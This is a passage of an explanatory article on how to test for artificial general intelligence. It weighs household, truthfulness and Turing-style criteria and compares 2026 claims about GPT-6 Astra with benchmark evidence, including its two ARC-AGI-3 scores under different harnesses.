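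Some tasks will remain out of reach. A person with LeCun's shuffled nerve might never learn to sort laundry by colour, and Carlsen could not beat the best chess programs however much he practised. The examiner still needs to set a reasonable standard, such as that of a competent adult with a month's practice.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as an hour of learning. A program can practise for years of simulated time in one afternoon. The 350 moves in Q-learning's test exclude the four billion used to choose its settings. The examiner would have to count attempts as well as hours, and include any practice the developers did on similar tasks.

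### Tools and groups

People do much better with tools. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out with a pencil that 317 times 913 is 289,421, so one of Yampolskiy's examples no longer applies. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen can look up the oven's manual, and someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can check an encyclopaedia. Scientists with a computer could probably work out how the device in LeCun's example had shuffled the fibres.

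Armstrong noted that groups of people with data, computers and enough time are much more generally intelligent than individuals. A family can cook, repair a shelf and calm a toddler at the same time, and a university can answer questions that no single professor could. He later added that institutions have blind spots too, so even a well-equipped group wouldn't meet either criterion perfectly.

If people may use tools, the machine should have them too. But with unrestricted help, the household criterion would test almost nothing, since a chatbot with a bank account could pass by hiring a cleaner. The examiner should allow help only if the agent still has to use the ability being tested. For example, a robot tested on cleaning a bath may read the label on a bottle but not call a person to do the scrubbing. A system tested on truthfulness may search a library but not ask a human expert for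 the answer.

If all of humanity counts as one agent, it is fairer to compare it with a large collection of AI systems. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that an agent combining all existing programs would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Nobody can merge people's skills in the same way. However, such an average depends on how much weight each problem gets, and a collection of specialised programs might still fail at a task outside all of its specialities.

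### Scoring by degree

The last repair is to drop the pass mark. For the household criterion, the examiner would report how often the robot succeeds at tasks of each difficulty, and how often people do. For the truthful-answer criterion, the examiner would graph correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. People would score highly but not perfectly, so their mistakes would no longer count against the criterion.

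This would also show differences that are lost in a single verdict. Two robots might each complete 60 per cent of their tasks, one by doing all the simple ones and the other by doing only laundry. Only the first would be much use to someone who couldn't predict what help they would need.

The result depends on how the examiner measures difficulty. If the examiner counts the minutes a competent adult needs for a task, people will tend to look like generalists because the scale is based on their own abilities. If the examiner counts the steps a computer needs, people will look erratic, because they can recognise a friend in a crowd, which takes a computer many steps, but make mistakes in long sums that take it very few. An examiner could publish both graphs, but someone deciding whether to leave a robot alone with an elderly relative would still have to choose a pass mark. The score of a good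 human carer would be a sensible starting point.

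## What the criteria say about the AI systems of 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said on X that AGI had arrived, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

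Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. The head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and Huang was replying to that remark (The Next Web, 2026). A commercial interest doesn't make Huang wrong. But he had said in March that AGI "has already been achieved", according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, so Astra can't have been what first convinced him.

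Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and the people who replied to them used several. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. They would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said there will probably never be a single test, because of the "general" in the name. Rebecca Johnson, quoted in the same article, objected to inferring an "AGI era" from particular test results.

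Researchers who worked on AGI long before it became popular also disagree. Musser interviewed three of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the early large language models, which could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and ability as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and an early chatbot was general but not very good. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the robot student test, has used Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark.

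Bach objects to how the system learned, which is close to Chollet's standard, while Agüera y Arcas considers only the range of tasks it can do. They could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Goertzel's remark is harder to classify because he said only that the system does nothing he can't, which is also true of a calculator. If he had said that it can do everything he can, it would meet most definitions of AGI by his account.

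### Comparing Astra with the published tests

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 10 September 2026) compares Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The older tests include Turing's game, the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. The paper also considers newer benchmarks for text and computer use, and long-standing research on robots and driverless cars.

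For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from OpenAI's earlier models. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it produces something its designers can't explain by how they designed it. The Turing evidence may not apply to newer models. GPT-4.5 passed for human when a prompt gave it a character to play, and a newer model could do worse simply because its developers had trained it not to pretend to be a person.

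Astra's own results are mostly for questions and computer work. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, with tools. Neither score shows whether Astra meets the truthful-answer criterion, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it answered the other 42.8 per cent of the exam falsely or admitted that it didn't know.

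OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a "hallucination" score of 4.2 per cent, down from 12.2 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to measure only how often the model makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, such as whether it can open a file. A model with a low score may therefore still invent other facts, such as a politician's date of birth.

On physical tasks, the Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence. Some direct evidence now exists for housework, such as the 37 per cent that one team measured in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, but it falls well short of showing competence at arbitrary household tasks.

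The Society also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. The Metaculus question likewise requires a single system to pass all four parts.

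The Society concludes, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is an AGI. Its review separates direct tests of Astra from earlier models' results, from estimates, and from abilities for which it found no comparable evidence. A missing result therefore isn't a failure, but it does count against the claim that the system can do nearly everything, because that claim requires evidence about the untested tasks too.

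### One model, two scores

The most disputed number is Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a player that tries everything at random scores badly even if it eventually succeeds.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores on games the foundation had not published, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same and the software around it was different. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed long conversations so that they still fitted into the model's input. ARC Prize tried each harness with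 Astra set to different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter affected Astra's score much more than the effort setting did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the lowest setting, far above its best result without it. That run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

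A person in Astra's position in the Standard harness would forget their reasoning after every move and have to rely on a notebook. If they played badly, most people would blame the memory loss rather than a lack of intelligence. But someone who hired them would still have to cope with the memory loss.

In Legg and Hutter's terms, the adapter, which is the software that stores the model's reasoning, can be counted as part of the agent or part of its environment. If the agent is the model alone, the adapter makes its environment easier. If the agent includes the adapter, ARC Prize tested two different agents, and one did much better than the other. Either way, a statement about Astra's generality is incomplete unless it names the adapter, just as a statement about a robot's generality is incomplete unless it names the arm and cameras.

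There are reasonable arguments for both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to how people play, since the human players kept their memory between moves. OpenAI says that its two changes match the way customers use the model and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize describes a difference in memory, not in prompts, which doesn't support a complaint reported by Live Science that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. A better complaint is that the preserved reasoning is hidden, so outsiders can't check what the model carried forward.

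Many reports made the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure comes from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had repeated this comparison, and gives 62.7 against 7.8 as the fair one. The older model also scores higher with better memory. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that companies may use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

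### How well people do on the same games

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. Both can be true, because the 100 per cent describes what people can do collectively. For *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who got one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI systems. It kept a game only if at least two people completed it. On the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

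OpenAI made its estimate from the official records of human play, and a low human figure would benefit the company. But ARC Prize's counts make an average of about 48 per cent believable, because players who got stuck had often cleared several levels first. If the estimate is right and the unpublished games are about as hard as the public ones, Astra beats the average tester even with the Standard harness.

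The level-by-level comparison is more demanding. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the baseline by ranking only the people who completed a level by how many actions they took and choosing someone near the middle, such as the third of five. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

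This is strong evidence that Astra learns unfamiliar games of this kind quickly, but the action count includes only what happens inside the game. It leaves out the decades of life a person from San Francisco has had before the first move, and Astra's training on an enormous amount of text and other data, which Bach objects to. Chollet's own definition of intelligence takes that earlier experience into account.

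The games are also narrower than real life. ARC Prize says they are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". They are better evidence of generality than chess, since the player doesn't know the rules in advance, but they don't involve decisions like whether to tell an old man's doctor about his wet pyjamas.

An experiment with a different agent, SARBLOH, suggests that other systems have more difficulty working out what is going on in a game than playing it efficiently. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), SARBLOH cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and scored 59.4 per cent, and a second run with extra features scored 63.5 per cent. In the first run it matched or beat the human baseline on 66 per cent of the levels it cleared. ARC Prize noticed something similar in the leading models,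 which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

### Grading performance and generality separately

Agüera y Arcas's distinction between breadth and level of ability is also the basis of Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework that rates a system by whether it is narrow or general and by how well it performs. The performance levels begin with "emerging", which is about equal to an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems perform at least as well as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The framework can therefore classify a chess engine as superhuman and narrow, and a mediocre chatbot as emerging and general.

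Under the framework, physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required. A text-only system can therefore reach any level without doing housework, and Stephen Hawking would qualify despite his paralysis. Diario TI adds that the framework treats autonomy separately from capability, so people could still closely supervise a highly capable system.

Astra is hard to place on this scale because most published scores don't show how it ranks against skilled adults. It solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, which few mathematicians could do, so it would surely rank above the 90th percentile in mathematics. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office work, it scored 41.4 per cent, and a competent office worker might score higher or lower. A system is "competent" in general only if it reaches that level on most kinds of task, which can't be established by averaging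 percentages from tests of different difficulty.

Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research company Forrester, call Astra an early form of competent AGI. They use Forrester's own criteria of learning, collaboration and building tools, not DeepMind's percentiles. They concede that Astra's learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is still unreliable and that it needs close supervision. This is a generous use of "competent", because a worker who forgot each day's training overnight would be hard to call competent in most jobs.

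OpenAI's Charter sets a different standard. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of realistic professional tasks, but OpenAI's table gives no human scores, so it doesn't show whether Astra outperforms humans on them. The figures also leave out lifting, driving, cooking and nursing, which make up a large part of the economy.

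### Ten abilities and two totals

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, borrows its tests from psychology. It starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups using more than a century of test results. The battery covers ten of these groups, each worth 10 per cent, and only a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. The published totals are 27 per cent for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57 per cent for GPT-5, from 2025:

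| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, the ability to keep what they learned yesterday. Forrester concedes that Astra has the same weakness. Extra software can hide it, for example by saving notes and giving them back to the model. The battery tests abilities one at a time partly to avoid giving credit for such workarounds, so its results might differ from those of a test like ARC-AGI-3, where people disagree about the harness, among other things.

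Hallucination falls under retrieving memories, together with how quickly a system can produce words and ideas. Truthfulness is therefore only part of one of the ten abilities. A system that constantly invented facts but did everything else perfectly would still score at least 90 per cent, although it wouldn't count as an AGI. The truthful-answer criterion gives false answers far more weight.

The battery leaves out movement and touch so that it measures the mind and not the quality of its limbs and sensors. But it does this inconsistently, because seeing and hearing are worth 20 points and the speed section includes moving a pointer. A text-only system can't score more than 80 per cent, and neither could Helen Keller, who was clearly generally intelligent. The total is useful for finding a model's weak points, but requiring 100 per cent excludes some people for reasons that have little to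 do with intelligence.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that it is a mistake to place AI on a single scale from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. Astra fits this description. It solved almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, but it lost track of a robot's arm while controlling the robot in a simulated flat.

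Their main argument is that there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. The battery's results show how much the choice of formula matters. GPT-5 scores 57 per cent if all ten abilities count equally, but if the overall score is that of the weakest ability, both GPT-5 and GPT-4 score zero. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, because its weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

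Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think it is unfair to treat human tasks as neutral. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a person in the deep sea would achieve very little. A chatbot's failure in a kitchen is likewise weak evidence about its intelligence, because it was never equipped to act there.

A good result on a single test, such as an IQ test, can mislead. Among people, skill at IQ puzzles may go along with other abilities, so a high score is some evidence of those too. But there is little reason to assume that this correlation holds for a machine that learned in a completely different way. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think that makes them generally intelligent.

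This counts against both sides of the argument about Astra. A record score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that the model can manage a care home, and a silly mistake doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. People who search for such mistakes will keep finding them even in very capable systems, though the mistakes still matter to anyone who has to rely on the system.

The argument still allows some rankings. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so it ranks higher under any weighting that counts at least one of those seven. A single scale becomes misleading when each system is better at something. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, by 41.4 to 31.4 per cent, but trails it on Humanity's Last Exam, by 57.2 to 65.0. Which of them is more generally intelligent depends on how much weight office work gets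 relative to expert questions.

### The criteria against the evidence

The table lists the main criteria alongside the evidence about particular systems. "Not tested" means the results listed don't measure what the criterion requires.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Household criterion | The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge winner completed 48.2% of attempts at known, simulated tasks; Astra completed 37% by one team's own count | Not met |
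| Coffee test | A robot in Shanghai made coffee, but with a procedure it already had | Not tested |
| Truthful-answer criterion | Four leading 2025 models scored below zero when wrong answers carried a penalty; OpenAI's launch scores for Astra don't separate false answers from abstentions | Not met by the 2025 models; not tested for Astra |
| Five-minute Turing test | Judges took GPT-4.5, playing a character, for the human 73% of the time | Met |
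| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Astra scored 62.7%; OpenAI puts the average human tester at 48% on the public games | Met if the average tester sets the standard; not met if the pass mark is 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Astra scored 99.9% | Met |
| OpenAI's charter | Astra scored 41.4% and 59.3% on two tests of professional work, with no human scores for comparison | Not tested |
| DeepMind's "competent" level of general AI | Few of Astra's scores come with percentiles of skilled adults | Not tested |
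| *A Definition of AGI* | GPT-5 scored 57%; the pass mark is 100% | Not met by GPT-5 |
| The *Nature* commentary's definition | Its four authors judge that the best models have the required breadth and depth | Met, in their judgement |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate the score of a real machine | Not tested |
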